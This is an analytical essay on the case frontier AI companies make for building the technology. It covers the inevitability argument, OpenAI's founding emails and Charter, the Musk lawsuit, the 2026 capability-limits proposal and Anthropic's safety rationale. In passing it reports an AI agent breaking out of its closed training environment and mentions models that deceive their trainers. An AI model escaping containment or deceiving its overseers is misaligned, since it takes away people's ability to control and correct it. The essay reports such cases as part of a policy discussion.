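# Why frontier AI developers cite large societal stakes as a reason to build the technology

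## The argument in outline and the terms it uses

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Several of their leaders argue that AI could do enormous good, such as by curing most major diseases, and also enormous harm. They give both possibilities as reasons to build the technology and for talented people to help.

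It is puzzling that many AI developers cite the technology's potential harm as part of their reason for building it. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel reported in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026) that a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic quit the industry in September 2026, saying that the people building AI privately believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Engineers who believed that about a bridge would stop building it, but many who believe it about AI carry on. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned in November 2026 that AI was moving too fast, Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, likened the news to a headline from the satirical newspaper *The Onion*. The developers' case for continuing is an argument with several steps, and people who accept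 one step often reject the next.

### The terms

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. California's Senate Bill 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines the category by computing power. It covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts heavier duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. The law counts a single incident as "catastrophic" if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, a threshold far below the outcomes the developers themselves talk about.

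Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers and users intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) adds that the intentions may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, so two people who both want aligned AI can want different things.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks. Altman said in February 2026 that early versions might be only a couple of years away, according to Fortune (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asks readers to imagine a "country of geniuses", about 50 million of them, appearing somewhere in the world around 2027, in a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Recursive self-improvement is the process by which AI systems build more capable AI systems. It worries people because each round could come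 faster than the last, leaving less time to notice a mistake.

This is no longer remote. In November 2026 an AI system proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes AI passing human ability in one domain after another.

### The five premises

That November essay opens with a short piece of autobiography. Amodei began as a biologist, moved to AI in 2014 because he thought it would speed up medicine, and soon came to see serious risks as well. He found no easy answers to them, and that sharpened what he calls the "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all." He decided that he should. His reasoning, together with the versions other builders and employees have given, comes down to five premises:

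1. The stakes are very large either way.
2. Somebody will build the technology anyway.
3. How people build it changes the outcome.
4. This company would build it better than the alternative.
5. This person's joining makes a difference.

The first premise would be false if AI stalled near its present level, or if very capable AI turned out to have only ordinary effects. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues still counted a plateau, along with dramatic acceleration, among the plausible scenarios for 2030. Some critics think that the companies exaggerate the stakes because they profit from doing so. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) conceded that almost everyone who has made such claims about their own work has been wrong, "often laughably so", and that the company might be biased. But the premise can hold even if such AI is far from certain. A footnote in the same document claims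 only a better than 10% chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade, and a one-in-ten chance of something on that scale would still matter a great deal. The case for a stall was also stronger in 2023 than it is now.

The claim that somebody will build it anyway is false if the leading companies could hold back, or governments could make them, and the technology would then arrive much later or not at all. In its weak form, the claim is that AI will arrive if nobody makes a serious effort to prevent it, which is hard to dispute. In its strong form, it is that AI will arrive whatever anyone does, and a builder who wants to set aside the option of stopping everyone needs something close to this. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, called humanity's passage into the age of powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable". By November he was calling a halt "both infeasible and undesirable".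 Only infeasibility supports the claim that somebody will build it anyway, because a person who thinks a halt undesirable may have no view on whether it could work.

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) criticizes the claim that AI is inevitable as a story its developers promote, along with the idea that only they can keep people safe from it. Even if developers sincerely believe the claim, acting on it helps make it true. Each company that builds AI because it expects others to gives those others the same reason to build.

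The claim that dangerous AI will be built anyway also leaves open when it will be built. If a company's abstaining would delay it by three years, there would be three more years to work on safety. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), treats lost time as the main case against working at these companies. It also offers the reply that computing power keeps growing whether or not anyone uses it to train frontier models, so a slowdown now could lead to faster and more dangerous progress later, when systems are closer to the threshold that matters. That reply is weaker if a slowdown would also restrain the growth of computing power.

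The third premise, that how people build AI changes the outcome, can fail in two opposite directions. Anthropic's 2023 document sorts the possibilities by how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. In the optimistic scenario existing techniques nearly suffice, catastrophic safety failures are unlikely whoever builds, and the document accepts that the stakes of anything Anthropic does are then much lower. In the pessimistic scenario nobody can control a system broadly more capable than people are. Care in building it does not help, and the document concludes that nobody should develop it. Only in the range between, where safety is difficult but achievable, does it matter greatly who builds and how. (Misuse is a partial exception, since safeguards against it matter even if alignment is easy.)

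Amodei puts himself in that middle range when he rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. Bengio and colleagues give some support from outside the industry when they write that AI's trajectory "is not fixed" and will depend on choices by developers, governments, institutions and communities. Three of those four are not AI companies, and one can accept that choices matter a great deal while thinking that legislatures make the most important ones.

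The fourth premise compares Anthropic with an alternative, and the result depends largely on which alternative is chosen. It might be a less careful rival in the same position, the same race with one fewer company, or the same people working for a regulator. Anthropic can look better than a reckless competitor but worse than a smaller, slower field. The premise is false if the company is no more careful than others, or if its care does less good than its competition does harm. That harm is a race to the bottom, in which competition pushes companies to cut safety to keep up. Amodei argues that a careful company also makes its rivals safer, though he grants that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

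*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes judging labs by whether they could notice that their efforts were failing and would then stop scaling up, rather than by whose plan is best. It concludes that every major lab fails this test. This bears on the third premise as well as the fourth. As Anthropic itself warned, the pessimistic scenario may look like the optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, so a company that cannot recognise failure cannot know whether its care is doing any good.

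The last premise is false if somebody else would do the job about as well (replaceability), or if the person's work would mostly help the company move faster. People also use replaceability to excuse work that may do some harm, on the grounds that another engineer would have done it anyway. 80,000 Hours considers this argument weak. A job offer is evidence that the company expects more from this candidate than from the next one, and high salaries and fast hiring suggest that talent is scarce. The excuse also conflicts with the case for taking the job, because if another engineer would do the same work, hiring this one adds little benefit as well as little harm.

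### Why large stakes justify nothing by themselves

A little arithmetic separates the first premise from the others. Suppose there are only two outcomes, a good one and a catastrophe, and call the difference in value between them V. Let p be the probability of the good outcome if the company builds, and q the probability if it does not. The expected effect of the company's building is then

V × (p − q).

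The first premise is that V is enormous, which doesn't establish that p is larger than q. If the company raises the chance of a good outcome from 80% to 81%, building adds a hundredth of V in expected value; if it lowers the chance to 79%, building subtracts the same amount. Making V ten times larger makes both the gain in the first case and the loss in the second ten times larger. Large stakes make it more important to act well, but this applies equally to someone who builds, someone who declines to, and someone who campaigns for a ban.

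The reason to build has to come from the other premises, each of which rules out a different reason not to build. If nobody else would build the technology, the company could remove the danger by abstaining, though the benefits would be lost too. If care made no difference, the company would gain nothing by being the careful developer. If the company were no better than its rivals, joining them would gain nothing.

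Regulation is harder to set aside, because a company can build and also ask for laws, and Amodei's November essay is mostly a proposal for legislation. Anyone making the argument must therefore show that building adds something to the lobbying. The stakes alone do little to determine what a company should do. For example, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) gives keeping people in control as the reason both to continue building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Something other than that goal has to settle the balance between building and restraint.

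The formula leaves out outcomes between triumph and disaster, as well as the view that some acts are wrong even when they improve the odds. 80,000 Hours appeals to something like that view when it finds a strong common-sense case against doing harmful work oneself, even if someone else would do it otherwise.

### The company's argument and the individual's

The company's argument goes from the first four premises to the conclusion that the company should exist. The individual's argument adds the fifth premise and concludes that this person should work there. The two are hard to tell apart in Amodei's essay, where the question that haunts him is whether he should work in the field, and his answer leads to the founding of a company. Combining them is natural enough for a founder, because without him there might be no company to assess. The same reasoning does not apply to the thousands of candidates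 he says Anthropic has since recruited, because the company will exist whether they join or not.

Under the formula, a person's work at a company can do good even if the company does harm overall. For an employee, p and q are the chances of a good outcome with and without that person at the company. The company's overall effect is present in both, so it cancels out. 80,000 Hours reasons this way when it holds that some jobs, such as alignment research or protecting models from theft, can reduce risk even at a company that increases it overall. So did the philosopher Joe Carlsmith when he left the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in late 2025. He thought the company was probably net positive, meaning that it leaves the world better off overall, but he wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that this was "not a decisive crux" for him, provided that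 his own work there did good.

Someone can therefore reject the fourth premise and still join, but the argument for joining then depends more on the fifth. The work must do good in spite of the employer, whereas at a good company it might do good just by helping the employer. It is at least as easy to think the world is better off with Anthropic and still turn down an offer, because the next candidate is nearly as good or because a government institute needs the same skills more.

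### Sincere motives and sound arguments

People who build AI have motives besides this argument. Some hope for AI's benefits. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. Someone with that history has a reason to want AI soon, whether or not a rival would build it first. Some are curious about hard problems, as people in any science are. The jobs also bring money and prestige, and 80,000 Hours describes employees who stay longer than they think they should because of how their pay is structured. Others want power. Goertzel claims that Elon Musk, alarmed about AI in 2014, later tried to build it himself and to control as much of it as he could.

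Such a motive does not refute the argument, because whether people mean what they say and whether it is true are separate questions that need different evidence. A surgeon may sincerely believe in an operation that does not work, and a salesman may recommend the right car for the commission. The evidence for sincerity is what people do when acting on their stated beliefs means giving something up. Judging whether the argument is sound requires asking what would have happened if the company had not existed or the person had not joined.

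Motivated reasoning falls between honesty and lying. It means reaching a conclusion because one wants it to be true, usually without noticing. Goertzel analyses Amodei's September call for a slowdown in terms of "civilized self-deception". If he is right, this explains how Amodei came to his view, but the view may be correct. Outsiders would still have a reason to rely less on Amodei's testimony, which matters when much of the evidence is held inside the companies.

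Sincerity matters to the argument itself at one point, the claim that this company would build AI better than the alternative, because that claim is partly a prediction about how its leaders would behave under pressure. Amodei writes that Anthropic believes it possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". If he means it, and could stop despite pressure from investors and rivals, Anthropic differs in an important way from a company that would continue. If not, the fourth premise loses much of its support. Landymore reported that at the end of November 2026 Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model, to improve security and alignment. That is some evidence that he means it, though a six-week delay is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping.

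## DeepMind, and the later companies founded in answer to someone else's project

The claim that somebody will build AI anyway matters most when a founder is deciding whether to start a company, because the founder can still decline and leave the field with one fewer competitor. A lawsuit has made public some of the emails that OpenAI's founders wrote at that stage. They feared the technology but, seeing that Google and its subsidiary DeepMind were already building it, concluded that they should build it too. Elon Musk later cited Google and OpenAI when he started xAI, and Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI to start Safe Superintelligence. DeepMind is the exception, because it came first and had no leading rival to respond to.

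### DeepMind before there was a race

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, when few scientists would say in public that they were working towards human-level AI. Hassabis often described the plan as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else, by which he mainly meant science and medicine. Some of that has happened, and in 2024 he and his colleague John Jumper won a share of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

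In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, a forum whose members have long discussed AI risk, Legg ranked AI as the top risk of the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. When the interviewer asked how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction, Legg said the probability might be 5% or 50% in the period soon after human-level AI, and that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders sought safeguards in the sale. Press accounts describe two conditions: Google would set up an ethics board, and nobody would use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. Google never published the board's membership. The founders then spent years asking for more independence. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks, in which the founders had sought a legal structure like those nonprofits use and argued that no single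 corporation should control such powerful AI.

In February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. Hassabis, who had started DeepMind fifteen years earlier without a serious rival, co-signed the explanation for the change, which cited a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead. This is the claim that somebody will build the technology anyway, applied to countries instead of companies.

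### "Someone other than Google"

Musk had invested early in DeepMind, but he came to distrust Larry Page, the Google co-founder who now controlled it. *OpenAI Email Archives*, a LessWrong compilation of the founders' correspondence with readers' comments, quotes an interview in which Musk says he used to stay at Page's house and talk with him late into the night about AI safety. Musk thought Page was not taking safety seriously enough, and he gives this as the reason OpenAI exists. A *New York Times* account quoted in the same compilation describes the two men arguing at a party, where Page looked forward to many kinds of intelligence competing and the best one winning. Musk said humanity would then be doomed, and Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital life.

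On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, emailed Musk about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. His answer was "almost definitely not", according to the copy of the email that Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces from court records. In that case, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would earn startup-like pay. He added that they would of course support all regulation. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

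Much of the case for founding a company is already in that email. Altman goes straight from the claim that AI is coming to the question of who should build it first. He gives a reason it shouldn't be Google but doesn't yet say why anyone else would be better, and he doesn't explain why nobody could stop AI. Readers of the *OpenAI Email Archives* disagreed about how carefully the founders had thought this through. One inferred from the correspondence that they never had. Another replied that Musk and Altman had both read *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI, and had both met Bostrom in 2015. The emails can't settle this because they include only what the parties to a lawsuit produced or chose to publish.

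The emails do show that Altman wanted to get the lab under way before releasing a public letter on regulation, which he was also preparing in June 2015. He proposed to release the letter with a message that, now they were doing this, he had been thinking about what constraints the world needed for safety. Musk agreed to the whole plan, according to Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*. The order made tactical sense, since a man with a laboratory gets a better hearing. But it meant that they started a new project before making any public attempt to find out whether restraint was possible.

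The plan for governing the technology was just as informal. Altman proposed a five-person board of himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires, who would decide what counted as "the good of the world" when that was unclear.

When the company launched that December, OpenAI (2015) wrote that it was hard to fathom how much human-level AI could benefit society, and equally hard to imagine how much damage it could do if people built or used it wrongly. OpenAI concluded that the world would need a leading research institution able to put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. Donors had committed $1 billion, and the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

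Greg Brockman, who had helped build the payments company Stripe, described a motive other than rivalry in *My path to OpenAI*. He wrote that "moving humanity to safe human-level AI" was the one problem he could imagine happily working on for the rest of his life. In November 2015 he told Musk that he hoped to enter the field as a neutral group and turn the conversation towards humanity winning, whichever company got there. That neutrality was hard to keep up. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reports that in 2016 Musk, by then OpenAI's co-chair, wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if they won.

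### The Charter and its promise to step aside

By 2017 the founders had decided they could not compete without a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers. Musk wanted control of it. In September Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him and Altman that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can). They said they shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might create one, so it made no sense to adopt a structure under which Musk could become a dictator himself. They also told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement, and asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation. Musk replied the same day that he would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to staying, because otherwise he would be a fool paying for their startup.

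The founders had started OpenAI because they did not trust Google with the technology, and within two years they also distrusted one another. Anyone who thinks the stakes are enormous and other people's judgement is unreliable has a reason to want control, and to leave if someone else gets it. Musk next proposed folding OpenAI into Tesla, his car company. In emails quoted by Fortune (2024), he called Tesla the only path that could "even hope to hold a candle to Google", though he thought its chance of becoming a counterweight was small. He left the board in 2018.

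That year OpenAI published its Charter, which defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Two of its clauses are in tension. One states that OpenAI has to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to influence how AGI affects society, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". This is a stronger claim than the one in Altman's email. If only the leading developers have influence, a careful company cannot accept being a year behind, and every company that reasons this way has to keep pace with the fastest.

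The other clause was meant to prevent a race late in AGI development, which might leave no time for adequate safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

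A promise like this can slow a race if rivals believe it, since a leader who expects help has less reason to rush. But OpenAI would decide whether a rival was value-aligned, and the rival it had most reason to expect in the lead was Google, which its founders had set out to beat because they distrusted it. OpenAI would also have to keep the promise when it was probably close to success itself and its staff and investors had the most to lose by stopping. There is no public sign that OpenAI has ever invoked the clause.

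OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the promise in 2023 as part of a structure that would align the company's incentives with a good outcome. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which set out the company's operating principles anew in April 2026, does not mention it. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, reads the omission as the end of the promise, though the new principles don't formally withdraw it. Altman instead expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That could prove significant, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to giving up anything in particular.

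### What staying at the front cost

The billion dollars of 2015 was not enough. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control, with a cap on what investors could earn, and Microsoft invested $13 billion between then and 2023. OpenAI has since explained that its structure "would have to evolve to attract the capital necessary for the mission". That follows from the Charter, which requires OpenAI to be at the cutting edge. Staying there is expensive, and most people with enough money to fund it want a return.

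In 2023 OpenAI described the cap as a safeguard that left it no incentive to chase profit without limit and "risk deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous". Two years later it sought a more conventional structure. Fortune reported that more than 30 experts, including nine former employees, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene because the original plan would have let the company buy its way out of the nonprofit's control. OpenAI then said that the nonprofit would stay in control. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit kept about 26% and Microsoft held 27%, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. Gioino (2026) points out in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*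 that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement with the restructuring.

Musk sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had abandoned the founding mission and profited from doing so. He said they "stole a charity". He had given $38 million, and he wanted the court to make OpenAI and Microsoft pay up to $150 billion into the nonprofit, remove both men and dismantle the for-profit business. OpenAI's lawyers answered that his money had come without conditions, that he had backed a for-profit arm himself, and that he was suing to hurt a competitor. There is some evidence for the second point. In November 2015, before OpenAI launched, Musk wrote that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better.

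After a three-week trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had waited too long to sue, having known of the conduct he complained about for more than three years. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). One of Musk's lawyers announced an appeal. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's finding.

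The verdict therefore leaves open whether OpenAI's founders broke a promise to the public. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, the jurors also did not decide OpenAI's "unclean hands" defence, the argument that Musk could not complain of betrayal because he had tried to hire away OpenAI's staff for a rival business.

### xAI and Safe Superintelligence

Musk incorporated xAI in March 2023. Later that month he signed an open letter asking all laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. In mid-May, within those six months, he wrote to a Twitter colleague that purchases of GPUs, the chips that train AI models, were "necessary" and that xAI would pay for them. Buying chips doesn't breach a pause on training, but it suggests he expected the pause to fail.

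In the spring and summer of 2023, Musk said publicly that OpenAI had become a profit-seeking business tied to Microsoft, that Google had not taken safety seriously, and that he wanted to offer a third option. He said in July that he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but did not think that was realistic, so xAI would try to build it in a good way. By this he meant an AI driven mainly by curiosity about the universe, which he thought would preserve humanity because a world with people is more interesting than one without them. This is a thin basis for safety, since a curious system might keep humans only to study them, as people study insects. The rest of his argument is the one Altman made in 2015, except that Musk added OpenAI to the developers who should not build the technology first.

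OpenAI had also lost people to other new companies by then. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left to found Anthropic in 2021. Sutskever left in 2024 and that June started Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They called building safe superintelligence the most important technical problem of the time, and said the company would have that one goal and no other product, so that short-term commercial pressure would not affect its safety work. They did not name OpenAI, but the comparison was clear. They also planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, so Sutskever's response to commercial pressure in the AI race was to enter it with a company meant to be free of that pressure.

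### The proposal of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman proposed that frontier developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its own future. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold.

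Their reason differs from OpenAI's original concern in 2015, that the wrong company would build advanced AI first. They now argue, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), that even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is far enough beyond human understanding, in which case having the right company build it first would not solve the problem.

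As a yardstick they favour perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For a passage of N words (strictly, word fragments), it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ ),

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th word after seeing everything before it. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, so it is as unsure as someone choosing among eight equally likely words. Lower is better. OpenAI calls the measure its "closest approximation of model IQ". Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who proposed the idea, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare across companies and that it misses the gains a model makes by reasoning at length before it answers. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

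Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the November proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. In some respects the proposal is weaker than OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which the same two men signed with Sutskever. *Governance of superintelligence* suggested capping how fast frontier capability could grow each year and said that the world would probably need an international authority with powers to inspect and audit. Altman asked the UN Security Council for shared standards in September 2026, but the November proposal gives governments no role.

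It is still relevant to the claim that somebody will build AI anyway. The two men say that in September, after an AI agent broke out of its closed training environment, OpenAI halted work on its strongest models "at a real competitive cost". So a leading developer can stop for a while, but it loses ground if it stops alone. They argue that shared rules are meant to keep cautious companies from falling behind. In 2015 Altman thought nobody could stop AI, but he now thinks the leading companies could agree on how far to take it.

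### Whether the prediction caused the race

In 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever gave the fullest defence of the inevitability claim. They thought it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" to stop superintelligence, because its benefits are so great, the cost of building it falls every year, more and more people are trying to build it, and technology is already heading towards it. They argued that stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail.

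OpenAI helped create part of this evidence, since the number of companies was rising partly because OpenAI was one of them and because its former employees and co-founders kept starting more. The argument is also in some tension with the rest of the document, which suggests that tracking computing power and energy use could make international inspection workable. The two positions are consistent if inspectors could restrain a few giant projects for some years but could not keep everyone away from the technology forever as it gets cheaper. That view seems reasonable, but it supports only the claim that a permanent ban would fail. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* likewise rejects stopping development "forever" but says that slowing down at critical moments would probably be important. Neither document argues that a delay would be useless.

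A small example makes the charge of self-fulfilling prophecy more exact. Suppose there are two possible builders, and each scores the outcomes by how good they are for the world. If both hold back, each scores the result 4. Building alone and carefully scores 3, a race between the two scores 2, and holding back while the other builds scores 0. Let r be the probability a founder assigns to the other building. Building then has an expected score of 3 − r and holding back has 4 − 4r, so building looks better whenever r is above one third. If each founder puts r at a half, both build and the result is 2. If each puts it at a fifth, both hold back and the result is 4. In both cases the founders want what is best for the world and choose sensibly given their beliefs, so the results differ only because of what each expects the other to do.

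If a founder would rather build alone than have nobody build, and so scores building alone 5, building is better at every value of r and the founder's estimate of r doesn't affect the decision. The charge therefore has most force against people who say they would rather nobody built the technology yet. Musk took that position when he said he would pause if he could. OpenAI as a company mostly did not, since it wrote in 2023 that a permanent stop was neither possible nor desirable. An agreement on limits, such as Altman and Brockman now propose, is the natural way out when developers would rather nobody built, because it gives each side a reason to lower its estimate of r. If they would rather build alone, the agreement would also need a penalty for breaking it.

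The founders' best reply is that the real world has far more than two possible builders. If 50 groups each had only a 5% chance of starting a serious project, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. One founder's decision not to start a project hardly changes that figure, and cheaper computing adds more groups every year. On this view, if OpenAI had not been founded, someone else would soon have taken its place, perhaps someone less worried about safety.

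History gives this reply some support, since much of the science was clearly coming whatever Altman and Musk decided over email. DeepMind's founders started in 2010 out of ambition and scientific hope, when there was no race to join. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, without OpenAI's involvement. Google announced a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021, eighteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

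There is strong, direct evidence that OpenAI sped up Google's work. Google had kept its language model LaMDA from the public, partly out of caution about what it might say. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red", released a rival chatbot within four months, and merged DeepMind with Google's other main AI laboratory. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google in February 2023 that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". OpenAI also influenced how many rivals there are. Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence all had founders who had helped to start OpenAI or had worked there, and many other competitors entered the field only after ChatGPT had shown how valuable the technology could be. These companies are therefore weak evidence of how many rivals there would have been without OpenAI.

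The founders were probably right that somebody would eventually have built very capable AI, but if they thought their own entry would make little difference to the timing, they were wrong. Nobody can say by how many years OpenAI sped up development, because there is no way to observe the same decade without it.

One commenter on the founders' emails cites the New Testament saying that temptations are bound to come, but woe to anyone through whom they come. The commenter takes from it the rule that people should accept that AI will arrive but not hasten it, and thinks the results have vindicated this rule. That conclusion is too strong, because nobody knows what Google would have done without competitors. Altman would have answered in 2015 that the rule leaves the technology to whoever has the fewest scruples. His argument holds only if the new company is better than the one it was founded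 to counter by enough to make up for AI arriving sooner.

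## Anthropic and the claim that a careful company makes the industry safer

Seven former OpenAI employees, led by Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, founded Anthropic in 2021. Several former employees told Nolan (2026), for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the founders left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some added that personal conflicts between Dario Amodei and Sam Altman played a part.

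So far, this argument resembles the case for founding OpenAI, with OpenAI now in the role Google had then. But Anthropic also claims that its example makes other companies' AI safer. That claim matters because rivals will train many of the most capable systems whatever Anthropic does, so much of the risk it hopes to reduce comes from models it doesn't control.

### Why a safety company would train frontier models

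Anthropic's 2023 *Core views* document begins with its forecast that the computing power used in the largest training runs, which had been growing about tenfold a year, would grow roughly another thousandfold in five years. In 2019 several of the future founders had worked out scaling laws, which describe how predictably a model improves with more computing power and data. Many of Anthropic's staff thought the expected growth could bring human-level performance on most tasks, and they compared the likely impact to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions. Nobody knew how to make very powerful systems behave reliably well, and competition might push companies or countries to use systems they could not trust. Anthropic wrote that it might prefer the change to take centuries, but that it had to prepare for what it expected.

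Anthropic next argues that safety researchers need the most capable models. Some of the worst dangers, such as a model that deceives the people training it, may appear only near human level. Some safety methods also work only on large models, including constitutional AI, in which developers train a model to follow a written set of principles. Researchers have to test how well such methods work as models grow, and if large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence will have to come from large models. Anthropic thinks paying for access to another company's model is not enough, because researchers need the model itself to retrain it or study its internal workings.

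These are good reasons for somebody to do safety research with full access to frontier models. But the founders already had that access at OpenAI, so to justify a new company, Anthropic also has to argue that OpenAI would not have put the research to good use.

Anthropic acknowledged that research done for the sake of safety might hasten dangerous technology, but also that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying outdated models. At first it leaned towards caution. It trained the first version of Claude, its AI model, in the spring of 2022 and used it for research instead of releasing it, and it generally did not publish methods for making models more capable. According to the transcript of a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Amodei said the delay lasted roughly six months and that the company had been unsure of the model's safety.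 OpenAI released ChatGPT in the meantime. Anthropic gave up a real commercial opportunity by waiting, but did not prevent the rush that followed.

Amodei's later writing raises a difficulty for the 2023 argument. In September 2026 he wrote that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compared studying alignment on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, safety research on those models was worth less than Anthropic suggested, and so was being at the frontier so early. The company could reply that constitutional AI and other methods carried over to stronger models, and that a laboratory founded in 2026 would have started too late. That reply seems fair, but it defends Anthropic's early work as preparation, and a pause in 2023 would also have allowed more preparation.

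### What Anthropic said it would do in each scenario

*Core views* gives Anthropic a different role depending on how hard AI safety proves to be. If it is easy, the company's alignment work would mostly bring AI's benefits sooner, and the company might turn to helping policymakers with misuse, job losses and shifts in power. If it is moderately hard, Anthropic would mainly identify dangers, find safe ways to train powerful systems and spread those methods to others. If it is close to impossible, Anthropic would gather evidence that no technique can prevent a catastrophe, and raise the alarm so that the world's institutions could stop anyone from building powerful systems. If the problem is slightly less hopeless than that, the company might call for a halt to AI development while researchers kept working on safety.

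Because the worst case may be hard to recognise, Anthropic concluded that it should act as though that case were possible unless it had enough evidence to rule it out.

People would take a warning seriously from an AI company that argued for ending its own business, because it would have so much to lose. But for the same reason, the company is less likely to reach that conclusion. Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he doesn't specify what finding would change his mind or who would decide. In 2023 Anthropic planned something close to a test for this, a public promise to develop models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet set safety standards. It made such a promise later that year and dropped part of it in February 2026.

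### A calculated bet

*Claude's Constitution*, the document Anthropic uses to train Claude's values and conduct, contains the shortest official version of the argument. In it, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues call the company's position peculiar because Anthropic is developing what it thinks may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history. They describe this as "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier than to leave it to others. They also say commercial success is part of the plan, because it pays for research on frontier models and gives Anthropic more influence over policy and industry norms.

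Later in the same document, Askell and colleagues concede that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop AI quite differently, with more caution, less commercial pressure, and more attention to whether AI systems have interests that matter morally. They still take full responsibility for the company's choices, and apologise to Claude for any unnecessary harm it may suffer.

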